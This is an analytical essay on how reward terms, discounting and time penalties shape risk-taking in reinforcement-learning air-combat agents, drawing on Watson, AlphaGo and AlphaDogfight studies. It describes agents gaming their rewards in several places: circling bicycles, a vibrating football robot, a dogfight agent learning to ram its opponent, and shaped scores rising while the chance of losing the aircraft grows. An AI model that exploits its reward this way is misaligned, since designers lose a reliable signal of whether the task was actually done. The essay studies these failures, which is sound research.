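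Against an opponent who responds, boldness helps only if the larger risk brings some advantage. In Pontiggia's two-player games, each player tries to win all the other's money, for a payoff of 1 or 0, and a larger stake improves the player's odds in that round. She shows that when the game is unfair to one player, it is an equilibrium for that player to bet boldly and the other timidly, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In a simpler version where stakes don't affect the odds, it is an equilibrium for both to play timidly, however unfair the game. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, taking more risk did bring an advantage, because an agent that kept closing in did more damage per second, though it also exposed itself to more.

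*Subfair red-and-black with a limit* proves that bold play is not always optimal at bad odds if the casino caps stakes at certain levels. A fight in which each pass can do only limited damage is closer to that case, so the theorem for uncapped bets doesn't justify going all out in every exchange.

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, by Cabral and Anderson, uses ahead and behind in a sense closer to their everyday meaning. In its economic model, two competitors can change how much their relative position fluctuates but not its average movement. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Their payoff rises with position between a lower and an upper limit, and unlike in the gambling problem, they receive it continuously. The pattern can therefore arise without a strict win-or-nothing reward, when a player far behind has little left to lose.

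### Evidence from game-playing programs

IBM's Watson, a program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, illustrates how maximising the chance of winning can lead to risky choices. A player who finds a square called a Daily Double stakes part of their score on one question. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) used reinforcement learning over millions of simulated games to train a neural network to estimate Watson's chance of winning from any point in a game. For each possible stake, they averaged the estimates for a right and a wrong answer, weighted by how likely Watson was to be right, and looked for the stake with the highest average. They found that betting strictly by this rule "takes on a frightening amount of risk".

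In one practice game, Watson had $11,000, its two opponents had $4,200 each, and Watson had an estimated 75% chance of answering correctly. Under the rule, Watson would have bet about $9,300. The team's risk controls reduced the bet to $6,700, which lowered Watson's estimated chance of winning the game from 76.6% to 76.4% but made that chance more than 10 percentage points higher if it answered wrong. Across all such bets, the controls cut the average risk from 16.4% to 11.3% and lowered Watson's chance of winning a game by 0.3%.

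In Watson's case, then, the last small gain in winning chance required much more risk, and the gain may not have been real. Tesauro and colleagues list possible errors in the neural network, the simulator and the estimates of Watson's accuracy, any of which could be larger than a 0.2-point difference. A combat agent has the same problem. If training overestimates the value of a head-on pass by one point, an agent that maximises its success rate can choose the pass for that reason alone, and nothing in the score discourages it.

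The rule recommended a large bet although Watson was far ahead in that game. The bet was at good odds, and Watson found only about 1.5 to 2 Daily Doubles a game, so it couldn't build up its lead through many small bets of this kind. On average, the recommended stakes were lower for players in the lead, as predicted. For the last Daily Double of a game, the average stake recommended in simulations of past contests was $5,380 for players in the lead and $6,970 for those behind. Human contestants staked less than half as much in both situations.

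Small changes in score can reverse the best decision. Tesauro and colleagues describe a player with slightly less than half the leader's score before the last ordinary question. That player may have to attempt an answer regardless of their confidence, because otherwise defeat is certain. A player with slightly more than half may do best not to answer, however confident they are.

For Watson's televised match in 2011 against two former champions, the team changed the objective so that first place counted as 1, second as 0.5 and third as 0. Watson would then prefer a larger bet only if it added more to the chance of finishing first than to the chance of finishing third. Giving half a point for a draw in a dogfight follows the same rule. Tesauro and colleagues describe the change as an additional form of risk control. The team chose it only after long debate about how much second place was worth,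 which could not be decided mathematically.

In the board game Go, a program can maximise either its chance of winning or its margin in territory. A program that judges moves by territory may invade when it is already comfortably ahead, while a human player in the lead avoids such fights (Chen, 2004). AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, maximised its chance of winning. It sometimes gave up material to make a win more certain, according to the journal *Nature*, as quoted in the mathematics magazine *Chalkdust*.

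AlphaGo played less impressively when behind. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes the fourth game against Lee, in which AlphaGo lost its clear path to victory and began making threats that Lee could easily refute. Some of these moves lost it points or future opportunities. A good gamble needs some chance of working, but when every available move has almost the same tiny estimated chance of winning, an agent that maximises that estimate has little basis for telling a sensible gamble from a pointless one. A combat agent in a hopeless position could have the same difficulty and make wild manoeuvres as a result.

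Such behaviour can also be programmed rather than learned. The program in *Bidding in Spades* (2019) has rules that make it take more risk when its opponents are about to win the card game and less when its own side is. It otherwise maximises expected points, but near the end of a game, a bid that loses points on average may still raise the chance of winning.

### When the dangerous attack is the right choice

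A head-on pass can look dangerous yet win more often and lose less often than the alternative. $W - cL$ is then higher for the pass at every non-negative $c$, so no penalty for losing would change the agent's choice. This may be the case when the agent aims much better than its opponent.

None of Falco's 20 fights against Lockheed Martin's agent in the final ended in a draw. Without draws, winning more and losing less are the same thing, so a success-rate objective may explain little about why Falco fought as it did there. It could explain more about how Falco learned the tactic. Darcey traced the early head-on shots to a stage of training in which ordinary manoeuvring had begun to end in draws. If draws and deaths earned the same reward, an agent that kept drawing would have gained from any tactic that won some fights, even if it lost almost all the others. This is a guess, since Heron did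 not publish its reward, and Bell's description of it included minimising the agent's own risk.

An attack that wins more often but also loses more often is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how much better a draw is than a loss. Shepp (2009) retells the Dubins–Savage problem as the story of a debtor whom the mafia will kill unless he repays in full. If he owes $8 and has $4, he loses nothing by staking all of it, so the success-rate objective is right for him. A fighter that must stop a bomber before it reaches a city is in a similar position, since a draw lets the bomber through.

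Uncrewed aircraft strengthen the case for accepting losses. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* describes them as cheap and free of risk to personnel, and Greco mentions their use in hazardous missions to protect pilots. These are good reasons to set $c$ low, but not to set it to zero, because an aircraft that survives can fight again.

Most training episodes end after one fight, so the reward does not include this future value. If the agent in the first example repeated the same policy until it lost, with a repaired aircraft for each fight, it would win $W/L$ fights on average, which is 2 for the head-on attack and 10 for manoeuvring. In the second example, the attack destroys about 1.7 opponents for each aircraft lost and manoeuvring destroys 5. The attack still wins more per fight, which could matter more in an emergency. But a commander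 with a limited number of aircraft and a long campaign would probably choose manoeuvring, and an agent trained on single fights cannot learn this preference.

The agent's behaviour from different starting positions is some evidence of which objective it has learned. An agent that maximises its chance of winning should gamble more as its prospects worsen and take the safe shot when that shot wins most often. If it starts directly behind its opponent, with an easy shot available, and still swings round for a head-on pass that wins less often, maximising its chance of winning can't explain the choice. The cause might be incomplete training or some other reward that the agent collects along the way.

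## Rewards paid during the fight: position, closeness and time

Most air-combat agents receive rewards throughout the fight as well as at the end. They may gain a little at each step for pointing at the opponent, or lose a little for being far away. A fight can last thousands of steps, so these small amounts can add up to more than the final reward. An agent that looks reckless may be trying to increase that total.

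### Why designers pay for more than winning

An agent rewarded only for winning must win by chance before it can start learning. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an aircraft pointed in a random direction has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being within the required 1 degree of the target, and a hit lasting one step does almost no damage. Pope and colleagues note that such an agent may never receive a reward and so never learn the task. Their simulator also took a lot of computation to run, so they could not run many fights that taught the agent nothing.

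*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* gives similar reasons for adding rewards during missile fights. But it also cites an earlier team that trained agents by rewarding only kills, so learning from results alone is possible, though hard.

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* that extra rewards based on human expertise can easily pull a policy away from the original task. Their method links the sparse reward and the hand-made one by a gradual path. The resulting agent won an average of 67.4% of its fights against agents trained on only one of the two rewards. This fits their argument, but a win rate doesn't show whether the hand-made reward made its agent more reckless or just worse.

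DeMay and colleagues warned that shaping tends to reward unintended behaviour. They preferred a curriculum, in which the agent starts with an easier task and moves a step closer to the real one each time it wins often enough. They thought a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) raises the same concern about shaping in language models, saying that each added term gives the policy something new to exploit.

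*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes the classic example, a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because part of every circle led towards the goal. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar problem in football, where a robot that earns reward for getting the ball may learn to vibrate against it and never shoot.

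### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which kind of shaping avoids this. Let a state $s$ be a full description of the fight at one moment, and give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. A designer might choose a higher potential for states in which the agent is closer to its opponent. When the fight moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

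$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ng and his coauthors proved that this extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent earns something for moving to a state with a higher potential, but has to give it back when it leaves.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows why in one line. Over a fight of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

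Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and the final term shrinks to zero if the fight goes on forever. The remainder is the same constant for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Shaping of this kind can still affect learning. Parr compares it to giving the agent a different first guess about how good each state is. A bad guess slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best. If training stops early, the agent may still be flying according to that guess.

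Ng and colleagues showed that, without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that any other form of extra reward will leave the best policy unchanged. A reward for pointing at the opponent could be harmless in one simulator but disastrous in another.

Real training also breaks one of the theorem's conditions, because its episodes end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that in episodes of finite length, the final term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, which gives the agent a reason to finish in a state with a high potential, whether or not it has won. Developers usually fix this by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the guarantee to opponents that also learn, proving that, with the same precaution, potential-based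 shaping leaves the equilibria of a game with several players unchanged.

### How a bonus for closing in can make a dangerous approach optimal

In the earlier invented example, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, attacking head-on scored 0.30 and manoeuvring for position scored 0.45. Now suppose the aircraft start 10,000 ft apart, and the designer adds 0.03 for every 1,000 ft the agent closes but deducts nothing when the distance grows. The head-on agent flies past its opponent, turns and comes back, so it closes a total of 20,000 ft in an average fight, while the agent that manoeuvres for position closes 8,000 ft. The sums omit discounting for simplicity.

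| Extra reward | Attack head-on | Manoeuvre for position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 per 1,000 ft closed, no charge for moving apart | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| The same, with an equal charge for moving apart | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| The same, with the potential set to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The one-way bonus reverses the ranking of the two policies because the agent earns it again on each new pass. The bicycle agent rode in circles for the same reason. A much smaller bonus would also have reversed the ranking, since the two policies tie at 0.0125 per 1,000 ft, or one-eightieth of a win.

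A penalty for moving apart removes the net reward from repeated passes, but in this example the head-on attack still scores higher because its fights end with the aircraft closer together. Head-on fights end with them 1,000 ft apart on average, compared with 7,000 ft for patient fights, many of which are draws. Setting the final potential to zero removes that advantage too. Both policies then gain exactly 0.30 from shaping, and the original gap of 0.15 returns.

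The agent's chances of losing the aircraft are the same in every row of the table. A developer who looked only at the training score in the second row would see it rise from 0.69 to 0.90 and might think the agent had improved, even though its chance of losing the aircraft had risen from 5% to 30%.

### What recent designs make cheap and expensive

Recent designs assign very different rewards to the same manoeuvre. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* both train teams of aircraft for missile fights beyond visual range. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers close combat with cannon and uses separate policies for engaging, attacking and defending. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo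 and colleagues, 2024), the agent has a single missile and faces an opponent that flies one of three fixed patterns.

| Design | Pointing at the opponent | Distance | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Earns reward whichever way the opponent faces | Closeness earns more; leaving the combat zone costs a fixed amount | A missile costs more as it approaches; losing an aircraft costs too |
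| *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* | The same | Closeness earns more | A missile costs more as it approaches; so does the team's defeat |
| *Light Aircraft Game* | Earns reward | Closeness earns reward; too much distance costs | Being a target costs; so does being shot down |
| *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, engaging policy | Earns most from behind | Full reward within gun range, less beyond it | Being destroyed costs |
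| Li and colleagues | Every degree off target costs | Every metre of distance costs | No cost |

In the two designs for fights beyond visual range, the position reward multiplies how directly the agent is flying at the nearest enemy by how close that enemy is. Neither factor depends on which way the enemy is facing, so at a given distance the agent receives as much reward nose to nose as it would from behind, and it can usually get nose to nose sooner. *Light Aircraft Game* also penalises the agent when the opponent is targeting it, so a head-on approach brings both the reward and the penalty, and the net effect depends on their sizes. In Pope and colleagues' policy for reaching the control zone, the reward for closing in applies almost entirely when the agent is behind its target, so a head-on approach receives almost none of it.

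*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a larger reward for a kill from behind, which also counts against a head-on approach. The attacking policy earns between 1 and 10 for a kill and loses 5 if the agent is destroyed. If an attack can end only in a kill or the agent's own destruction, a shot that earns 10 has a positive expected reward when it succeeds more than a third of the time. A shot that earns 1 has to succeed more than five times in six. This discourages a head-on pass with even odds, but an agent with excellent aim could still gain from one on average.

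Designers often penalise disengaging, with good reason, since an agent that can safely score zero by flying away may never learn to fight. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also penalises the agent's own loss more than it rewards a kill, sets the boundary penalty so high that an agent that shoots down two opponents and then hits the boundary ends with a negative total. But sound flying also includes leaving a bad fight. If the reward function penalises distance at every step, an agent that retreats because it has no good shot loses reward immediately, while any benefit comes later.

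The defending policy in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has the opposite incentive. It earns $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where the potential is its distance from the enemy divided by the size of the map. This is almost the form in the theorem, but the discount factor is missing. Parr remarks that practitioners sometimes skip it. The effect is easy to work out:

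$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = [\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is harmless. The remainder is a small reward at every step for being far away, which suits a policy meant to escape. If the potential rose with closeness instead, the same omission would leave a small, steady reward for staying close.

Penalties for incoming missiles encourage evasion, but they start only after the enemy has fired, so an agent can fly into a position from which the enemy can fire without yet being penalised. Evading can also reduce the agent's reward for pointing at the enemy. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, that reward is at most 0.4 per step after weighting, and the missile penalty is at most 0.3. If the enemy is at half the reference distance and a missile is at the distance the designers call safe, an agent flying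 straight at the enemy receives a pointing reward of about 0.24 per step and a missile penalty of about 0.11. Turning 90 degrees away immediately reduces the pointing reward by 0.12 per step, but the missile penalty falls only if the turn shakes off the missile or increases its distance.

The agent may still evade, because a defeat carries a penalty of 300 after weighting. However, that penalty applies only when the team is defeated, and a team can lose one aircraft and still win. Liu and colleagues add a separate penalty for each aircraft lost.

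None of these papers isolates the effect of one reward term on how often its agent attacks head-on. Their reward values show what the agents had an incentive to do, but only the agents' flying could show whether they did it. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator that could help. Users can choose reward terms, including those for closing on the opponent, survival, missile evasion and the final result, and switch any of them off by setting its weight to zero. The simulator reports each term separately, so a developer can see whether an agent earned its score by winning or by pointing at its opponent.

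### Discounting and the patient fight

Discounting can favour a quick attack even if the designer adds no reward for closeness. The discount factor applies once per step, so its effect in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. With a factor of 0.99, the weights on all future rewards add up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, which engineers call an effective horizon of 100 steps. Rewards beyond that horizon still count, but progressively less.

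Pope and colleagues used 0.99 for the policies that flew the aircraft, which acted 50 times a second, and for the policy selector, which chose among them 10 times a second. Sun and Tan's benchmark fights have one decision every 0.4 seconds, or 2.5 a second. The table applies the same factor to all three rates:

| Decisions per second | Effective horizon | Weight of an event 10 seconds away | Extra time the patient fight can take |
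|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 s | 0.7% | 0.8 s |
| 10 | 10 s | 37% | 4 s |
| 2.5 | 40 s | 78% | 16 s |

The last column returns to the scores of 0.30 for the head-on attack and 0.45 for the patient one. If the patient attack produces its result $k$ steps later, it is better only while

$$0.45 \times 0.99^k > 0.30$$

which holds for up to 40 steps. At 50 decisions a second, the patient attack has to finish within 0.8 seconds of the head-on one. Getting behind a competent opponent takes much longer than that. An agent that optimised only this discounted result would attack head-on, even though the objective charges as much for a loss as it pays for a win.

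Discounting favours the head-on pass by shrinking the better result of the slower fight almost to nothing. It doesn't hide the danger of the pass, because both aircraft can shoot during the same two seconds, so the agent's possible win and possible loss shrink by about the same proportion. Discounting does play down danger that comes later than the reward, for example when an agent takes a quick shot that leaves it slow and exposed 10 seconds afterwards. An agent that expects to lose also has a reason to delay, because a later loss is discounted more.

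This calculation describes an objective, and real agents can give later rewards more weight than it suggests. Pope and colleagues' finished agent combined both rates, and its selector had a time horizon five times as long as that of the policies it chose among. Those policies also earned rewards for position during the fight. An agent rewarded immediately for getting behind its opponent can learn to do so without relying on the reward for a kill 20 seconds later.

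Strictly potential-based shaping can't solve this problem, because it preserves the best policy for the discounted objective, and here that policy is the hasty one. To make a short-sighted agent patient, the designer has to change the discount factor, the decision rate or the objective itself. A reward for each step spent behind the opponent changes the objective. Such rewards are useful here because they can change the best policy, but this also makes them risky.

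Pope and colleagues also trained their policies on rewards summed over several steps, up to half a second of simulated time. This can speed up learning, but it leaves the discount on distant events unchanged. The fast policies would need a discount factor of about 0.998 instead of 0.99 to match the selector's 10-second horizon.

Heron hasn't published Falco's discount factor. Falco issued about 10 commands a second, so if its discount factor was also 0.99, it looked further ahead than the Lockheed Martin policies that flew the aircraft. That would be evidence against short-sightedness as the main reason for its head-on attacks. Researchers could test this directly by retraining one agent with several discount factors, keeping everything else the same, and counting the head-on passes.

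Discounting can also keep an agent from prolonging a fight to collect position rewards. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a good position earns up to 0.05 per step, the best possible kill earns 10, and the simulator runs 100 steps a second. If the attacking policy collects the full position reward at every step, it earns as much in two seconds as it would from that kill. Without discounting, it would do better to stay behind its opponent than to end the fight. With a discount factor of 0.99, collecting 0.05 at every step forever is worth only 5, so the kill is the better choice.

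### Time costs and time limits

Some designers charge the agent for each step to discourage dawdling. In the running example, suppose that any draw lasts the full 300 seconds of an AlphaDogfight contest. Patient fights, 45% of which are draws, might then average 160 seconds, and head-on fights 40. If each second costs $k$, the two policies tie when

$$0.45 - 160k = 0.30 - 40k, \qquad k = \frac{0.15}{120} = 0.00125$$

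A per-second penalty greater than 1/800 of the reward for a win makes the head-on attack the better policy. At that rate, the agent loses 0.375 over a full-length draw, more than a third of the penalty for being shot down. The designer may have intended only to stop the agent from wasting time, but the time penalty also heavily penalises survival without a win.

Penalties for distance and pointing error can also act as a time penalty. In Li and colleagues' reward, they apply at every step until the episode ends. A successful missile shot earns 800, and ramming the opponent earns nothing. The trained agent nevertheless learned to bring the opponent down both by hitting it with a missile and by ramming it. Li and colleagues call the missile the correct choice and count only missile hits as successes.

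They don't explain the ramming, but the reward may account for it. Distance and pointing error both fall towards zero on a collision course, bringing down the opponent ends the episode and its running penalties, and the agent receives no penalty for destroying its own aircraft. Their best runs still hit the opponent with a missile in 96.5% to 100% of test fights, depending on the opponent's flight pattern. Withholding the bonus for ramming was probably not enough to stop the agent from learning it, though the bonus for a missile hit still made the missile the more rewarding choice.

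Penalising distance flown creates a similar trade-off. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, Fu and Yang (2026) study a drone that must reach a target area undetected. They describe a good route as one with a low weighted sum of path length and exposure to threats. By that measure, a shortcut past an enemy is better than a detour whenever the distance it saves outweighs the added threat.

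A time limit can make a head-on attack the better choice even without a per-step penalty. Suppose 20 seconds remain and getting behind the opponent would take 40. The patient policy can only draw, which scores 0. The head-on attack wins 60% of the time and loses 30%, so its expected score is $0.60 - 0.30c$ if a win scores 1 and a loss scores $-c$. Attacking is better unless the penalty for a loss is more than twice the reward for a win. Earlier in the same fight, when there was time to manoeuvre, attacking was better only if $c$ was below 0.4.

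An agent can save risky manoeuvres for the end of a fight only if its observations show how much time is left, either directly or through something like the remaining fuel. Without this information, it can't tell the last 20 seconds from the first, so if the reward for a draw is low, it has to hurry throughout.

A short horizon weakens the effect of the time limit. A 300-second fight with 50 decisions a second lasts 15,000 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end is weighted at the start by $0.99^{15000}$, or about $10^{-65}$. The time limit can't influence the agent until the last few seconds. If the agent attacks head-on at the first merge, the time limit isn't the direct cause, though discounting might be.

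A timeout and a death can score the same in testing even if they earn different rewards in training. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), an episode ends when the opponent is eliminated, the agent loses its aircraft or time runs out. The success rate counts only eliminations, and the average time to eliminate an opponent counts a defeat as the full time limit. An agent that survives to the end without a kill therefore scores no better on either measure than one that dies in the first few seconds.

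## Two policies trained to shoot aggressively and conservatively

Pope and colleagues seem to have published the most direct comparison of rewards in a dogfight, which they made while building Lockheed Martin's entry for the AlphaDogfight Trials. They trained three policies to fly the same simulated F-16, with the same observations and learning algorithm, but gave each a different reward. The control-zone policy earned the most reward by getting behind the opponent and staying there, while the aggressive and conservative shooters earned the most by hitting the opponent. The complete agent combined these policies with a policy selector, a network that chose which of them should fly.

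### Paying for position or for aim

The control-zone policy's position reward depends on where the agent's nose points and on whether the agent is behind the opponent or in front of it. For the two shooters, Pope and colleagues replaced this reward with a penalty that depends only on where the agent's nose points. Their formulas give these amounts per step:

| Agent's situation | Control-zone policy | Either shooter |
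|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| Level with its wing, pointing at it | 0 | 0 |
| In front of it, pointing at it | −1 | 0 |
| Behind it, pointing directly away | 0 | −1 |

For a shooter, a well-aimed head-on approach scores as well as an approach from behind and is usually quicker to arrange. The control-zone policy, by contrast, loses a full point per step while it is in front of the opponent, however good its aim. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, and attribute this to the fact that their reward does not depend on the opponent's tail.

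The shooters' penalty also puts unusual weight on fine aim. Turning from directly away from the opponent to side-on reduces the penalty by 0.27 per step, and correcting the last 10 degrees reduces it by 0.28. This suits a gun that can hit only within 1 degree of the nose, and it gives the policy a strong incentive to hold its aim once the opponent is in front.

None of the three rewards, as published, includes a term for winning the fight. The policies gained reward for hits, aim and position, and lost it for being hit or for flying within about 300 ft of the hard deck. The shooters therefore can't have learned to attack head-on from a success-rate objective. An agent can learn the tactic from a reward that penalises every hit it takes, as long as the rest of the reward is the same whether it faces the opponent's nose or tail.

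The control-zone policy's reward also included a bonus for closing on the opponent from behind and a penalty for getting too close from behind, which was meant to prevent overshooting. The shooters' rewards had neither. (As printed, the formula penalises distances above 800 ft instead of below it, but the description makes the intention clear.) Because the shooters had no penalty for getting close and the control-zone policy's penalty applied only from behind, none of the three rewards penalised a head-on near-miss.

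Different starting positions complicate the comparison. Both shooters began every practice fight with one aircraft already in the other's weapon engagement zone, while the control-zone policy began half its fights at random positions. A policy that always starts within gun range gets little practice at getting behind its opponent. That alone might have made the shooters favour quick shots from any angle. Pope and colleagues' explanation is plausible given the reward formulas, but they don't report training a shooter from the control-zone policy's starting positions, which would have tested it.

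### Close hits and distant hits

The two shooters are easier to compare with each other. They practised from the same mix of starting positions, and their published rewards differ only in how distance changes the value of a hit. For each step with the opponent in its sights, the aggressive shooter earns a bonus that falls steadily from 4 at 1,000 ft to 2 at 2,900 ft. The conservative shooter's bonus is 3 throughout. The penalties for being hit mirror this. The aggressive shooter's penalty shrinks from 4 at 400 ft to 2 at 4,100 ft, and the conservative shooter's stays at 3. (As printed, the penalty has two minus signs that cancel and would turn it into a reward for being hit. The text calls it a penalty, which is surely right.)

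A further factor fades the bonus out near both ends of the gun's range. It halves the bonus at 1,000 ft and removes nearly all of it by 800 ft. The table combines the two:

| Distance | Contest damage per second | Aggressive shooter: hitting / being hit | Conservative shooter: hitting / being hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 ft | 0.20 | +2.4 / −2.9 | +3.0 / −3.0 |
| 2,000 ft | 0.40 | +2.9 / −3.1 | +3.0 / −3.0 |
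| 1,200 ft | 0.72 | +3.7 / −3.6 | +2.9 / −3.0 |
| 800 ft | 0.88 | +0.04 / −3.8 | +0.05 / −3.0 |
| 600 ft | 0.96 | 0 / −3.9 | 0 / −3.0 |

According to Pope and colleagues, the aggressive shooter goes for the most damaging shots, even when they leave it open to a counter-move. The conservative shooter tries to stay in a position where it can keep scoring, even if each hit does little damage. In defence, the conservative shooter avoids hits equally at all distances, while the aggressive shooter mainly avoids close ones. A former pilot and an Air Force officer judged these behaviours by watching a few recorded fights, and the team revised the rewards until the behaviour looked right. The paper gives no figures for how often either policy attacked head-on, how far away it fired or how close it passed.

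For most of the gun's range, both policies lose roughly as much reward from a hit taken as they gain from a hit scored. In the earlier notation, where $c$ is the penalty for the agent's own loss measured in wins, this is close to $c = 1$ for both. Inside about 2,250 ft, the aggressive policy is penalised more for being hit than the conservative one. These figures don't suggest that the aggressive policy was trained to put little weight on its own survival, despite its name. The comparison therefore tests the effect of rewarding close hits more, and provides little evidence about the effect of giving survival less weight.

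The table may also explain why Lockheed Martin's agent tended to break off inside 800 ft in the contest's final. At that distance, both shooting policies earned almost nothing for a hit but still received nearly the full penalty for being hit. The policy selector's reward used the same scaling. If the team used the printed formula, the reward favoured turning away at 800 ft.

Pope and colleagues suspect a different cause. Practice fights usually ended soon after the first hit, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooters more practice at gun range. This made a single pass much less likely to decide a fight, so a good position for the next pass became more valuable than a last shot in the current one. In the final, however, the first pass usually did decide the fight. The team also gave the agent no information about the opponent's health, so it couldn't detect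 when one more hit would win, and they say this trained it to give away fights it had nearly won.

The fading bonus and the extra health would both make an agent turn away early, and no published training run separates their effects. Whichever mattered more, the early turn may have been a side effect of a training shortcut, though an onlooker could easily have taken it for caution.

### How the shooters performed

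Pope and colleagues tested each shooter on its own against 13 versions of the complete agent, with 100 fights per pairing. They classed the versions with the most wins by gunfire as the most aggressive and those with the fewest losses as the most defensive. The conservative shooter averaged 28 wins per 100 fights against the most aggressive versions and 22 against the most defensive. The aggressive shooter averaged 19 against the most aggressive versions and 22 against the most defensive.

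These results are weak evidence that each style does best against its opposite. The aggressive group contains two versions and the defensive group three, and one version belongs to both. Gaps of three and six wins per 100 can also arise by chance in samples of 200 and 300 fights.

In the full results table, across all 13 versions (1,300 fights per shooter), the conservative shooter won 31% and lost 53%, while the aggressive shooter won 27% and lost 59%. The aggressive shooter did slightly worse on both counts, so no choice of $c$ would make it the better policy against these opponents. Each of the 13 versions had at least one of the two shooters on its own team, which may have affected the result.

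In a team, the pattern was different. Versions 3 and 4 of the agent had the same design, the same selector reward and the same control-zone policy, and differed only in which shooter completed the team. Adding up their fights against all three test opponents (an early version of the agent and the two shooters) gives:

| Shooter in the team | Wins | Wins by gunfire | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
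| Aggressive (version 3) | 136 | 126 | 73 | 91 |
| Conservative (version 4) | 159 | 152 | 92 | 49 |

Pope and colleagues measure aggression as wins by gunfire, and by that measure the team with the conservative shooter was more aggressive. It also lost more fights and drew far fewer. Under the scoring $W - cL$, the two teams tie when $c$ is about 1.2, so the team with the aggressive shooter is better only if losing an aircraft counts more than 1.2 times as much as a win.

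The other two-policy versions show the same pattern. Version 6, which also used the aggressive shooter, lost 74 fights, while the four versions with the conservative shooter lost between 87 and 105. Despite its name, the aggressive shooter did not make the team bolder, and the reason isn't clear. The selector may have used it only where it worked well, or the heavier penalty for close hits may have made it better at avoiding the most damaging hits.

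The selector's own reward also changed from position to aim. Up to version 6, it penalised the selector for being away from the opponent's tail. From version 7, except in version 10, it penalised pointing error instead. Wins by gunfire rose from 165 to 177 between versions 6 and 7, and losses fell from 74 to 70. Version 7 also added a third policy to the team, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

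### An agent paid only for hits

Version 10 had the reward most closely based on the fight itself. Its selector was scored only on hits, gaining reward for those it landed and losing the same amount for those it took. Version 11b used the same three policies, but its selector was also penalised slightly for pointing away from the opponent and more heavily for flying too low.

| Test opponent | Version 10: wins–losses | Version 11b: wins–losses |
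|---|---|---|
| An early version of the agent | 58–15 | 61–14 |
| Conservative shooter | 38–26 | 61–18 |
| Aggressive shooter | 54–18 | 62–26 |
| Total wins minus losses | 91 | 126 |

Most of the difference of 35 comes from fights against the conservative shooter, where version 11b won 23 more and lost 8 fewer. Against the aggressive shooter, it won 8 more but also lost 8 more, so which version is better against that opponent depends on whether an aircraft is worth more or less than a win.

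Over all 300 fights, version 10 won 150 and lost 59, while version 11b won 184 and lost 58. The extra terms seem to have made the agent finish fights it would otherwise have drawn, without making it die more often overall. In the invented example, a bonus for closing in during the fight made the dangerous policy optimal. Here the pointing penalty was at most 1 per step and a hit was worth up to 5, so the reward for aim was probably small enough to guide the agent without outweighing the danger.

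The penalty for flying low made no visible difference, as the versions with and without it each lost three fights by flying below the hard deck. Each of the three policies had already learned under its own altitude penalty, so there was little low flying left for a second penalty in the selector to prevent.

Starting positions probably aren't the main reason for version 11b's lead, though they could account for some of it. Version 11b also began more of its practice fights from positions like those in the contest, and the test fights used similar positions. But versions 7 to 9b, which had the same extra reward terms as 11b, practised from the same mix of positions as version 10, and each won between 176 and 191 of its 300 test fights, against 150 for version 10.

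Training time also matters. Versions 9a and 9b differed by one day of training, which raised the total of wins minus losses from 116 to 134, an increase about half the size of the gap between versions 10 and 11b. Pope and colleagues report no repeat runs with the same settings, so their table doesn't show how much the total would have changed if they had trained version 10 again.

### A cleaner experiment and what has come since

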